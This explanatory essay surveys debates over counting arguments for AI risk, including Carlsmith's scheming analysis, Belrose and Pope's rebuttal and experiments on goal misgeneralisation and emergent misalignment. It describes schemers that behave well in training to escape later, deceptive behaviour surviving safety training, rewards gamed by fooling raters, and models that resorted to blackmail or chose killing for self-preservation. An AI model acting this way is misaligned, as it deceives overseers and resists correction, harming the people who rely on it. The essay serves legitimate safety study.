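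The essayist also gave a better answer by considering all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. The essayist supposed that hardly any of these organisms would have legs, because most would be blobs of brain or something similar. Counting would therefore lead us to expect intelligent animals without legs, but evolution produces legs again and again because they are useful. We don't know how hard it would be to set up a process that just as reliably produces machines that don't kill us.

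The critic and the essayist partly agreed. Using numbers admittedly made up on the spot, the critic estimated that a random superintelligence would have almost no chance of being friendly. One built from a pretrained network, which has already been through a first stage of training on a very large amount of data, would have about a 20% chance, and further training would raise this to perhaps 50%. So even the critic thought the details of training mattered far more than the original count. The essayist agreed that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train their systems.

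They still disagreed about whether we need a starting probability at all. The essayist thought we might decline to give one when we know almost nothing about the process, a position known as Knightian uncertainty. The critic replied with a bet about a superintelligence that could not affect you, but whose actions you could find out about. You win a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone, and pay one cent if it does. The critic argued that it would be absurd to refuse, and that if you accept, you are treating one outcome as having some probability.

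But accepting this bet reveals very little about how likely you think survival is. Accepting pays on average if the chance of survival is more than about one in 100 billion, so you could accept without knowing whether the chance is 5% or 95%. The essayist took roughly this position, and was willing to bet at extreme odds but reluctant to bet at odds near 50/50. This is coherent for a spectator, who can turn down a bet, but people deciding whether to build the machine can't abstain in the same way, because not building it is also a choice.

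Another commenter objected that the essay amounted to an argument against using probability in any new situation. The essayist denied this. Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, but it doesn't specify where the first probabilities should come from, and the essayist claimed only that counting is not a particularly good source.

### Nobody draws an aircraft at random

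If you joined wings, engines and seats together in every possible way, hardly any of the resulting aircraft would get off the ground, and fewer would land safely. This is no reason to be afraid of flying, because engineers don't choose designs at random. They start with designs that have already flown, change them in ways they understand and test the results.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, raised this kind of objection to the classic arguments about AI in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In his view, the arguments may show that most possible AIs with certain features, such as large-scale goals, would behave terribly, but not that we are likely to build one of those AIs. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central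 argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling. He still regarded AI safety as a high priority.

Gyges compares the count of alien minds to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins, perhaps one in 10⁷⁷, do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have produced them by chance. Gyges likens this to thinking that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Mutations change existing proteins at random, but selection keeps the useful changes, so small improvements accumulate.

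Useful proteins also tend to resemble other useful proteins. The protein that lets us see green is about 96% similar to the one that lets us see red, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Evolution can reach a useful protein if there is a path of small improvements leading to it, however many useless proteins there are elsewhere.

The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science are a similar example. They show that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Some algorithms are still worth using because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems. Many of them resemble one another, so a method that solves one often helps with the next.

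According to Gyges, the same is true of minds. Developers work with data that mostly comes from humans and build systems that resemble earlier ones. We should therefore ask which minds they can build from what they have now, not how many minds are possible. Similarly, civil engineers can work out whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete.

Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky's case for disaster is fundamentally a counting argument, and quotes a 2013 article in which Yudkowsky warns about a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function". But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explicitly says it implies nothing about which AIs researchers would want to build. Gyges replies that people retreat to this modest claim when challenged, and otherwise argue as if the number of possibilities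 made disaster almost certain. That may be a fair criticism of how some people argue, but it doesn't refute a separate argument that training is likely to go wrong.

Selection can explain how evolution found proteins that work, but "work" here means that they help an organism reproduce. Some proteins in snake venom, for example, help the snake catch prey and can also kill people. A process that selects for something other than what we want can search a vast space of possibilities successfully and still produce something that is bad for us.

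### What designers can specify and check

Designers can reliably get one outcome out of a great many possible ones only to the extent that they can specify what they want and check whether they have got it. Suppose your safe has an eight-digit code. Someone who guesses has one chance in 100 million of opening it, but a friend you have told the code will open it almost every time, however many wrong codes there are. But the number of wrong codes matters a great deal if you don't know the code yourself or can't find out whether your friend heard it correctly.

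Aircraft engineers know what a crash is, and they can test an aircraft before passengers board it. But we may be unable to write down everything we want a machine's goals to include, and a test may show only that the machine behaved well during the test.

In an online discussion about alignment, one commenter said that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but that you could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. The commenter thought AI could be different, because a system might turn on its developers only once it was strong enough, or might go wrong in situations unlike its training, and such failures could come too suddenly to fix. Another participant replied that the comparison assumes somebody can sketch a bridge that would stay up, and that nobody can yet do the same for AI. A third asked whether bridges hadn't often fallen down for thousands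 of years before builders saw enough failures to develop exact models.

Christiano, who took part in the same discussion, preferred a comparison with computer security, in which you unzip a malicious file and your computer starts sending all your keystrokes to a stranger. He accepted that this is in some sense what happens by default, because software is insecure unless programmers take a lot of care. But he thought programmers should be able to prevent it by writing the code properly. Even if optimising for almost anything leads to disaster by default, he did not think it followed that trying to build useful AI does too.

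Software is a better comparison than aircraft, because security is hard to check. An insecure program can work perfectly for years, until someone attacks it. Its programmers designed every line, and it may have passed every test they thought of.

Gyges is more optimistic about checking, because developers can read every number inside a network, which they can't do with a human brain, and need only understand their current systems well enough to take the next step safely. But developers can read the numbers without knowing the system's motives, and Gyges accepts that networks can be very large and complex. Gyges argues that when developers move in small steps, things will go very wrong only if they badly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand their current systems. People who expect a disaster think developers could easily make either mistake.

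## Do most ways of training well produce a schemer?

Critics of counting possible minds say we should look instead at how developers train their systems. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* contains a counting argument that does this. Carlsmith accepts that developers will end up with a model (a trained AI system) that performs well in training, but he thinks that even among such models, there may be many more schemers than anything else. A schemer behaves well in training because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs.

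In training, a neural network attempts a task and receives a score, called its reward. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes the network's weights slightly, in whichever direction would have raised the score. A very large training run might include more than a million of these changes.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that could score well. A "training saint" wants gold coins, as its developers intended. A model with a misgeneralised goal might want any round gold object, and nobody notices because coins are the only ones it meets in training. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something else, such as as many paperclips as possible for the rest of time, and collects coins so that training won't change its goal before it can escape and pursue that goal.

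To score well without scheming, a model needs a goal closely tied to coins or to reward. A schemer can want almost anything, because wanting paperclips, staples or happiness could give it the same reason to collect coins now. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

### Strict and hazy counting

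Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version of this argument, which infers the probability of getting a schemer directly from the number of possible schemers. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, you might guess that he ate Chinese food, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may well have ignored all the Chinese restaurants. If you don't know what he likes, you may be inclined to spread your guesses more evenly over the cuisines than over the restaurants. SGD might similarly favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many of them there are.

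Training could also quickly overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose, as Carlsmith does for illustration, that there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage. This assumes that something in training counts against schemers, because no number of steps would separate them from honest models if both always did equally well.

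Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so unless we have a good explanation of why training won't produce one, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of ways matters, but we don't convert it directly into a probability. A model could also behave well in training because it wanted the staff who developed it to get a pay rise. Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because it requires one very particular goal.

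He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal but says it moves him anyway, and he wonders whether that is only because the people around him take scheming seriously. Based partly on other arguments, he puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25%. That estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans at most things, understands its own situation and coherently pursues goals, and that developers have trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

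The count also assumes that scheming would work. Carlsmith imagines going into the desert to stack bricks for a million years to earn a huge sum for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking bricks. He might come out obsessed with bricks, or at least preferring different charities. Similarly, training may keep changing a schemer's goal even while the schemer behaves perfectly, so behaving well might not protect the goal. A model might scheme for other reasons, such as wanting AIs in general to have power, whatever they do with it. But that goal is much more specific than "almost anything", and the more a story about scheming relies on such goals, the less the count supports it.

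### A parallel argument about addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) respond with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. Their argument is about overfitting, when a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam.

A small example shows how the argument works. Suppose a network has to add two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1. There are four possible problems, and the answer is always 0, 1 or 2. We can make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 tables that assign one of these answers to each problem, right or wrong. If we train the network on three of the problems, three tables match all the training answers, but only one also has the right answer to the fourth problem. If the three tables are equally likely, the network has a two in three chance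 of getting that problem wrong.

Belrose and Pope apply this reasoning to a real experiment, in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 100,000,000 possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, and therefore 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables of answers. The training set contained only 992 problems. Of the possible tables, 19,999^99,999,008 agree with every training answer, and only one of these also gets every other problem right. A table chosen at random from these would get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right, but the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

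People used to take this kind of argument seriously. A popular 2006 machine learning textbook has a similar argument about curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and nearly all of them go wildly wrong between and beyond the points. People also commonly assumed that a network with more adjustable numbers than training examples would overfit. Larger networks can represent more of the bad functions, so by this argument, they should do worse on new examples. But Belrose and Pope report that, with suitable training settings, wider networks usually do better and never do worse.

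Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that large networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training examples but fail on new ones. They "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks got nearly all the training examples right, but scored below 53% on new examples in a task where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network that also fitted the training examples scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks usually had weights quite similar to those of the good ones, so ordinary training passed close to many bad networks and still arrived at a good one.

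This is a serious problem for the strict argument. If the number of bad possibilities determined what training produces, networks would not be able to add. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit and still do well in training.

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had tested it. In his example, Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, so you guess that he went to the cinema last week, but he went golfing. Your guess was wrong, but this tells you little about where he had dinner. Carlsmith also asked how Belrose and Pope would handle a case in which one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and you know nothing else. It seems natural to give each resident a small probability of being the murderer, even though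 no random process picked the murderer.

The success of addition would be evidence against scheming if we knew why networks don't overfit, and if the same reason applied to schemers. Carlsmith asked whether schemers are the type of model that training favours. Knowing that training favours consistent models wouldn't settle this, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout but stops collecting coins once it is free. We would also need to know whether training favours consistent goals or consistent behaviour.

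Belrose and Pope also wrote that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, since it wouldn't be economically useful otherwise. One reader objected that much of the credit belongs to developers, who look at a network's mistakes when it generalises badly, guess what was missing from the data, collect more and train again. Another suspected that the first attempts to train networks had often gone wrong, and thought it unfair to use a problem that people had worked hard to solve as evidence about one they hadn't. Both objections seem reasonable, but the second needs evidence about how those early attempts went. Retraining a network on the mistakes developers can see also doesn't help if the network hides its mistakes.

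 how those early attempts went. Correcting visible mistakes is also no help against a model that hides them.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Their tables are functions, which specify an answer to every problem but not how to work it out. Training adjusts a network's weights, and a great many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Hubinger said a sound count has to include all of these settings, or all the programs that compute the function.

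Another commenter illustrated this with a computer's memory. In a smaller version with invented numbers, a program has to fill exactly 100 binary digits. Memorising the training answers takes 80 digits, and the other 20 can be anything, so there are 2^20 memorising programs, or about a million. Suppose each one answers the problems outside the training set differently. A general method for addition takes only 30 digits. The other 70 do nothing and can be anything, so there are 2^70 programs that add.

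Functions that memorise outnumber addition by a million to one, but programs that add outnumber programs that memorise by 2^50 (about a million billion) to one. The method for addition is shorter, which leaves more digits free to vary, so more programs implement it. On this view, counting never implied that networks should overfit.

A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A network trained on dots that lie roughly along a line will probably draw something close to a straight line through them, even though countless wild curves would fit just as well. The memory example suggests one possible source of this bias: simple solutions may take up more of the space of possible weights.

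There is some evidence that real networks are like this. One could set all of a network's weights at random, discard the network if it gets any training example wrong, and repeat this until many networks that fit the data have been collected. This is a form of Bayesian sampling, which starts with a spread of possibilities and keeps those that agree with the evidence. *Scheming AIs* cites work by Mingard and colleagues that treats SGD as an approximation of this procedure, along with Mingard's evidence that random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. If SGD does behave much like this procedure, the share of weight settings that produce a given behaviour is a reasonable guide to how often training will produce it.

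That would justify counting as a method, but we would still have to do the count. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, made this point in a 2024 memo. He agreed that counting weights was far more appropriate than counting functions, but said that applying it to scheming would require estimating how much of the space of weights leads to scheming and how much doesn't. You would need to know how many ways a network can implement each behaviour, and allow for the network's internal symmetries. For example, you can often swap two units inside a network, along with all their connections, without changing what it computes. Turner thought anyone who could make this estimate well could probably make fundamental contributions to deep learning theory.

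He also doubted Hubinger's claim to have been counting weights all along. In an earlier talk, Hubinger had compared kinds of model to religious figures. He said there was essentially only one "Christ", a model that wants exactly what we want because it is built the same way inside. But there were several "Martin Luthers", models that find out what to want by consulting something outside themselves, as Luther consulted the Bible. If you count weights, however, there should be an enormous number of networks of either kind. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level.

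Hubinger replied to the essay with the example of an idealised computer that reads an endless tape of random binary digits. A particular 10-digit program appears at the start of about one tape in 1,000, and a particular 20-digit program at the start of about one in a million. Short programs therefore come up far more often, even though every digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One of the essay's authors objected that neural networks look nothing like this computer. Hubinger said he was using it to expose a mistake in the essay's reasoning, and that he had no conclusive proof that deception was likely in real networks.

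Hubinger is right about the mistake. The addition example refutes a count of functions, and the people it is aimed at can say that they never meant to count functions. Counting over the space of weights is a better method, but nobody in this exchange estimated how much of that space corresponds to schemers.

### Are schemers simpler?

If training favours simple solutions, whether it produces schemers or honest models may depend on which are simpler. One argument that schemers are simpler is that a schemer can have whatever goal is easiest to represent, while a helpful model must have helpfulness as its goal, which is complicated.

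A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the argument from a preference for short instructions is the counting argument in another form. The list that begins "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" is much longer than the list that contains only "the goal is helpfulness". The unfinished instruction "the goal is", which lets the machine fill in the rest with whatever happens to be in its memory, is shorter than an instruction that names helpfulness. Each possible way of completing it is a goal on the long list, so preferring short instructions and counting the possible completions lead to the same answer.

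Carlsmith agrees that schemers may have simpler goals, but thinks the advantage is probably tiny. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Then honesty takes up no more than a millionth of the model. A capable schemer also has to understand honesty, because it needs to recognize what its developers are looking for. So the honest model needs no concept that the schemer lacks, and using honesty as its goal might add almost no complexity.

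A schemer also has to keep its real goal in mind, work out that good behaviour will serve that goal, and watch for a chance to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal, and that developers could increase the disadvantage, for example by giving models less time to think. But he isn't sure that either effect is large enough to matter.

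Belrose and Pope offer further reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in a test.

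These are the right kind of reasons, because they concern training itself. But Belrose and Pope give them only a few sentences and leave the details for later. The first reason would also apply to any model that reasons through long plans. The commenter who wrote about aardvarks accepted that most networks can't carry out an elaborate deception, and that a count would reflect this. But people who worry about scheming are asking about a model that can already plan well, so the difficulty of planning is no longer a reason to expect honesty.

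Hubinger pointed to an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained models to behave deceptively under certain conditions, then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but survived in large ones. He took this as strong evidence that training doesn't automatically remove deception. A critic replied that the researchers had put the deception there themselves, and that deception a model had worked out to serve some other goal might be easier or harder to remove. This is a reasonable objection. The experiment bears on whether scheming would last once it had started, but provides little evidence about how often it would start.

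### Does a network have a goal slot?

Belrose and Pope also argue against the idea that an AI's goal is a separate part of it. Some writers imagine that an AI has a "goal slot" and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, just as a satnav has a route-finder that works for any address you type in.

This matters for counting because Huemer proposes that we spread probability evenly only over whatever comes first in the order of explanation. If the contents of the slot explain everything the AI does, perhaps we may count possible goals, even though we may not count possible behaviours. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this way "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and talk of its goal is just a convenient way to summarise them.

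One of their reasons is that a goal slot is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one. A satnav used only for trips to the airport could store the turnings and discard most of the map. Developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separate reusable parts, so we shouldn't expect training to produce a separate goal slot by default.

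Another reason is that even an explicit goal inside a system may not describe what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. They think this system would be more likely to find plans that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, than to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. Exploiting the scoring isn't scheming, but it would still be bad for a patient who needed an operation, and it would result from searching hard for a low score.

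Belrose and Pope add an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but it would do equally well by snapping at small black dots, as long as the dots around it were usually flies. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because the theory didn't seem to settle whether the frog was aiming at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet, and SGD only has to produce AIs that do the same.

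A commenter replied that this works only in situations like those in the past. Evolution gave humans desires that used to lead to many children, but another reader pointed out that South Korea's birth rate has since fallen to 0.78 children per woman. If someone in a laboratory flicks black pellets at a frog, the frog will eat them, whether or not there is a fact about what it really wants. Reductionism about goals doesn't make this kind of failure less likely.

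Carlsmith thought that reductionism also left something out. If he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, his representation of that goal is part of the explanation of why he bought it. Another commenter said that you could describe a chess program by listing its move in every position, but it is much more efficient to say that it is trying to win. However their brains are arranged, people have goals that they reason about and sometimes hide from employers and voters. One of the essay's authors later said that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The section on goals was a fallback for readers who still thought that some form of the principle of indifference might make the counting argument work.

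Carlsmith doubts that real models will have neat goal slots, and he thinks this makes scheming less likely. If a model has begun to understand its situation but isn't yet getting the highest possible reward, SGD will tend to make whatever nearby change increases its reward. If schemer-like goals are very common, one of them might be the nearest goal that would earn full reward. In the same way, if there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese.

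Even if a city has more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones, the nearest restaurant may well be Mexican if all the Chinese ones are in the same distant neighbourhood. Schemer-like goals may be grouped together in this way, far from the model's current goals, because they all require the model to care about the distant future. A model whose habits all concern the task in front of it would have to change a lot to become a schemer. Correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty might take much less change. Carlsmith thinks these points favour models that don't scheme, but he isn't confident that they are enough, and he still worries that the nearest goal could be a schemer's.

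### Moving the coin

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, published in 2023, shows how training can produce the wrong goal and how developers can sometimes fix it. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent could run competently past it. This is goal misgeneralisation, because going right had matched the intended goal only in training.

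The researchers largely fixed the problem by moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay thought the counting argument made this result surprising. An astronomical number of strange rules would send the agent to the right in most training levels and to the coin in the few where it had moved, but make it do something else in new levels. The agent learned to go for the coin, presumably because that rule was simpler.

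So a small amount of well-chosen data can rule out a wrong goal, along with a vast number of others that nobody has thought of. But the researchers had to know what to vary. They could see that the agent was going right, so they could put the coin on the left and test whether it would go there instead. With a goal like honesty, it may be much harder to think of every difference between what we want and what the model has learned.

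The same method wouldn't work on a schemer. An agent whose only goal is to go right will lose reward when the coin is on the left. A schemer that understands the test will collect the coin wherever the researchers put it, just as an honest agent would. Both get full reward, so the reward can't lead SGD to favor one over the other. The mistake in the experiment was easy to see because the agent was far too simple to scheme.

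A count of weights that looked only at behaviour in training could not tell us how many of the networks were schemers. Suppose researchers sampled a million networks that fitted the training data and found that every one also did well on new problems of the same kind. A capable schemer would do well on those problems too. To learn anything about motives, the researchers would need to examine how the networks worked inside, or find a situation in which a schemer believed it could safely stop pretending.

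Carlsmith points out that a model can't scheme before it understands that it is in training. Until then, a model that wants paperclips but is rewarded for collecting coins has no reason to collect them, and SGD will correct it whenever pursuing its real goal lowers its reward. Developers could therefore try to test a model's goals in many varied situations early on, while it still shows them openly. But they may not know when a model has begun to understand its situation, and some models may understand it before they develop any long-term goals.

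### From a weak argument to a low probability

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25% for the kind of model he describes. But showing that an argument is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is false. To get as low as 0.1%, they need good evidence that training works against schemers, and their brief remarks about inductive bias don't seem strong enough.

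Several readers who disliked the strict counting argument made similar complaints. One thought it was too early to be so confident about the inner workings of future systems, and found it more plausible that developers would produce a schemer by accidentally rewarding deception, because a deceptive answer sometimes looks better to the person scoring it. That argument doesn't depend on how many goals there are. Carlsmith noted that his report also contains arguments about the path training takes, such as the one about the nearest goal, which the essay hadn't discussed.

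Carlsmith was willing to give the count less weight if better evidence came along. Similarly, if you're guessing where Bob will eat and learn that he loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, you can stop counting restaurants. Carlsmith thought the claim that training disfavours schemers was much more interesting than the philosophy of indifference, and that anyone with evidence for it should concentrate on that.

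Turner held that the well-known counting arguments provided roughly no evidence of scheming, and that without them scheming was much less likely. But he was talking about systems that developers first train to predict a huge amount of text, then adjust lightly using people's ratings of their answers. He didn't think that making such a system larger would alone turn it into a schemer. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own, and he worried about people giving AI systems large projects to carry out.

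Some of his opponents worried mainly about those other systems. One participant in the discussion of the essay thought scheming unlikely in a model that had only learned to predict text, but was much more concerned about later training, because developers who reward a model for achieving results over long periods are training it to plan. The participant accepted that models don't always come to value anything like what developers train them to value, but thought that they obviously might, and that this possibility should be taken seriously.

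## How human are the motives of AI systems trained on human text?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train it on people's ratings of its answers and, increasingly, on long tasks that a program can score. If training determines an AI's motives, you might expect a model that learned from human writing and human approval to have fairly human motives.

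According to the *human drives* hypothesis, a network that learns to predict what people write also picks up something like the motives behind the writing, and training on ratings then strengthens the kinder ones. According to the *alien drives* hypothesis, the network learns to write as a friendly person would, but something quite different from friendliness makes it do so, much as an actor can play a devoted nurse for years without caring about the sick.

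Everyday conversation is poor evidence for either hypothesis, because both predict the same polite replies. We would learn more from situations unlike anything in training, where the nurse and the actor might behave differently. If a model misbehaves there, we can ask whether its motive is a recognisable one, such as spite or loyalty, or one that no person has. We can also check whether its preferences stay the same when we reword the question, and look inside the network for whatever produces its answers. None of this would settle whether the model is safe, because human motives can be dangerous too, as a tyrant's are.

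### The comparison with evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems would have alien drives, and that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, yet humans came to love ice cream and peacocks grew enormous tails. An observer who knew only what selection rewarded would have struggled to predict either. Similarly, developers know what they reward, but not which motives the reward will produce or how a powerful system will act on them.

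Part of this case is a counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many possible goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of them would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply with the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many possible goals could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, and perhaps most of them aren't generous. But they say it would be silly to suspect a plot without specific evidence of one.

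The cookie example shows that the count alone proves very little. But we trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, including that very few of them are poisoners. We don't have the same experience of powerful AI systems, so the example applies to them only if we can reason about them roughly as we reason about people, which is disputed.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's genes, which hold very little information compared with its brain, but not what the animal learns during its life. SGD adjusts every weight in a network directly, which they think is more like how a person learns than how our species evolved. If a child grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, you can predict with some confidence that the child will think so too.

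This difference is a good reason to expect training to be more predictable than evolution. But SGD also had direct control over every weight in the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. SGD can make a network behave as its developers want during training without determining which of several motives produces that behaviour. The child also has a human brain, which may be disposed to absorb the morals of the people around it, and we can't assume a network has the same disposition.

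Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems in an online appendix. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. In a hypothetical scenario, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT began flattering users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the kind of behaviour to expect from alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is distinctly human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic.

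Their main complaint is that nobody can test the alien drives hypothesis, because Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour in advance. If an AI insists that it is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained it until it said so. The complaint is fair, but the human drives hypothesis has a similar weakness. People have done almost everything at some point, so almost anything a model learns to do from text will resemble something a person has done. For example, blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off fits a human fear of death and, equally well, any goal that a model can pursue only while it is running.

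The two sides also disagree about how much we can learn about later models from today's. Barnett and colleagues argue that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI is strong enough to kill us, because engineers will have tested their methods only on weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period before then in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. If they are right, we should get a chance to see how an AI's motives change as it gains power, although we would still have to recognise those changes.

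### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad gives another reason for optimism. Many of the best-known failures in training involve agents too simple to know what their designers meant. One agent earned reward for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end.

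Language models understand much more than this. Thorstad asked GPT-4o about the agent that collected keys but ignored the chests the keys opened, and it answered that this would be counterproductive, since the game gives points only for opened chests. He also cites research that found consistently high moral understanding in language models. He concludes that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

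However, a model can know what people value without caring about it. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand the victim's hopes very well. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that stochastic gradient descent shapes a model's goals directly, so the model doesn't first work out what its developers want and then decide whether to want it too. Training favours goals that give good results and perhaps goals that are simple. A goal can do well in training and be simple without being one that anybody intended.

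Thorstad's point still has some merit. If a machine's only fault is taking "cure cancer as quickly as possible" too literally, understanding the instruction better will fix it. Better understanding may also make good motives easier to learn, but a schemer needs the same concepts, as Carlsmith noted about honesty.

### Goals that go with reward

Ngo and colleagues propose a way to predict an AI's goals without counting the possible ones. Other things being equal, they expect a model to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. This expectation excludes most possible goals, because pursuing an arbitrary one, such as making paperclips, doesn't usually help a model earn reward for answering questions.

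Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people rate 1,000 of a model's answers, and in 30 cases the rater has a false belief about the subject. A model that always tells the truth will lose reward in those 30 cases, while a model that gives whatever answer the rater will find most convincing won't. Training will therefore push the model, slightly but repeatedly, towards a motive to be convincing, even though nobody asked for that.

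Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Amodei and others in which human raters were fooled. The raters gave feedback to a system that was learning to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, where it only looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it.

Raters' mistakes are one source of unwanted goals. A model might also learn to pursue reward itself, like Carlsmith's reward seeker, because that goal leads to reward whatever the task is. Or it might learn to pursue something that tends to accompany reward. Many real tasks involve acquiring resources, so a model could learn to pursue resources for their own sake, much as humans came to want social approval because it helped our ancestors reproduce.

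If this heuristic is right, we should expect fairly recognisable motives that nobody intended. An AI might want to be convincing, to get good marks or to have plenty of resources, as people do. These motives are more human than a wish for paperclips, but they could still be dangerous in something much more capable than we are.

Ngo and colleagues accept that a model may also learn good goals, but they worry about how its goals would interact. They imagine a model with two goals, being honest and making as much money as possible. It will look for profitable schemes that its idea of honesty allows. If that idea differs even slightly from ours, the schemes it finds will probably include some that we would call dishonest.

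The heuristic doesn't get rid of counting completely. The many possible goals of Carlsmith's schemers would all correlate equally well with reward, so we can't use the heuristic to predict which of them a schemer would have.

It also doesn't show how often training produces the wrong goal. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples of goal misgeneralisation to show the effect, and warned readers not to infer from them how likely it is in practice. In one example, a language model had to work out sums in which some of the numbers were missing, and could ask the user for them. When no numbers were missing, it still asked a question. It seemed to have learned to ask at least one question before answering. Few people have that motive, but it seems harmless.

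### Experiments on what models want

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the retrained model selected open-ended questions on other subjects, and about 20% of its answers were badly misaligned. It suggested that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis and gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o did none of this when asked the same questions.

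The researchers also trained a version on the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. This version showed almost no such change. The change apparently depended on the assistant seeming to harm an unsuspecting user, not just on the insecure code.

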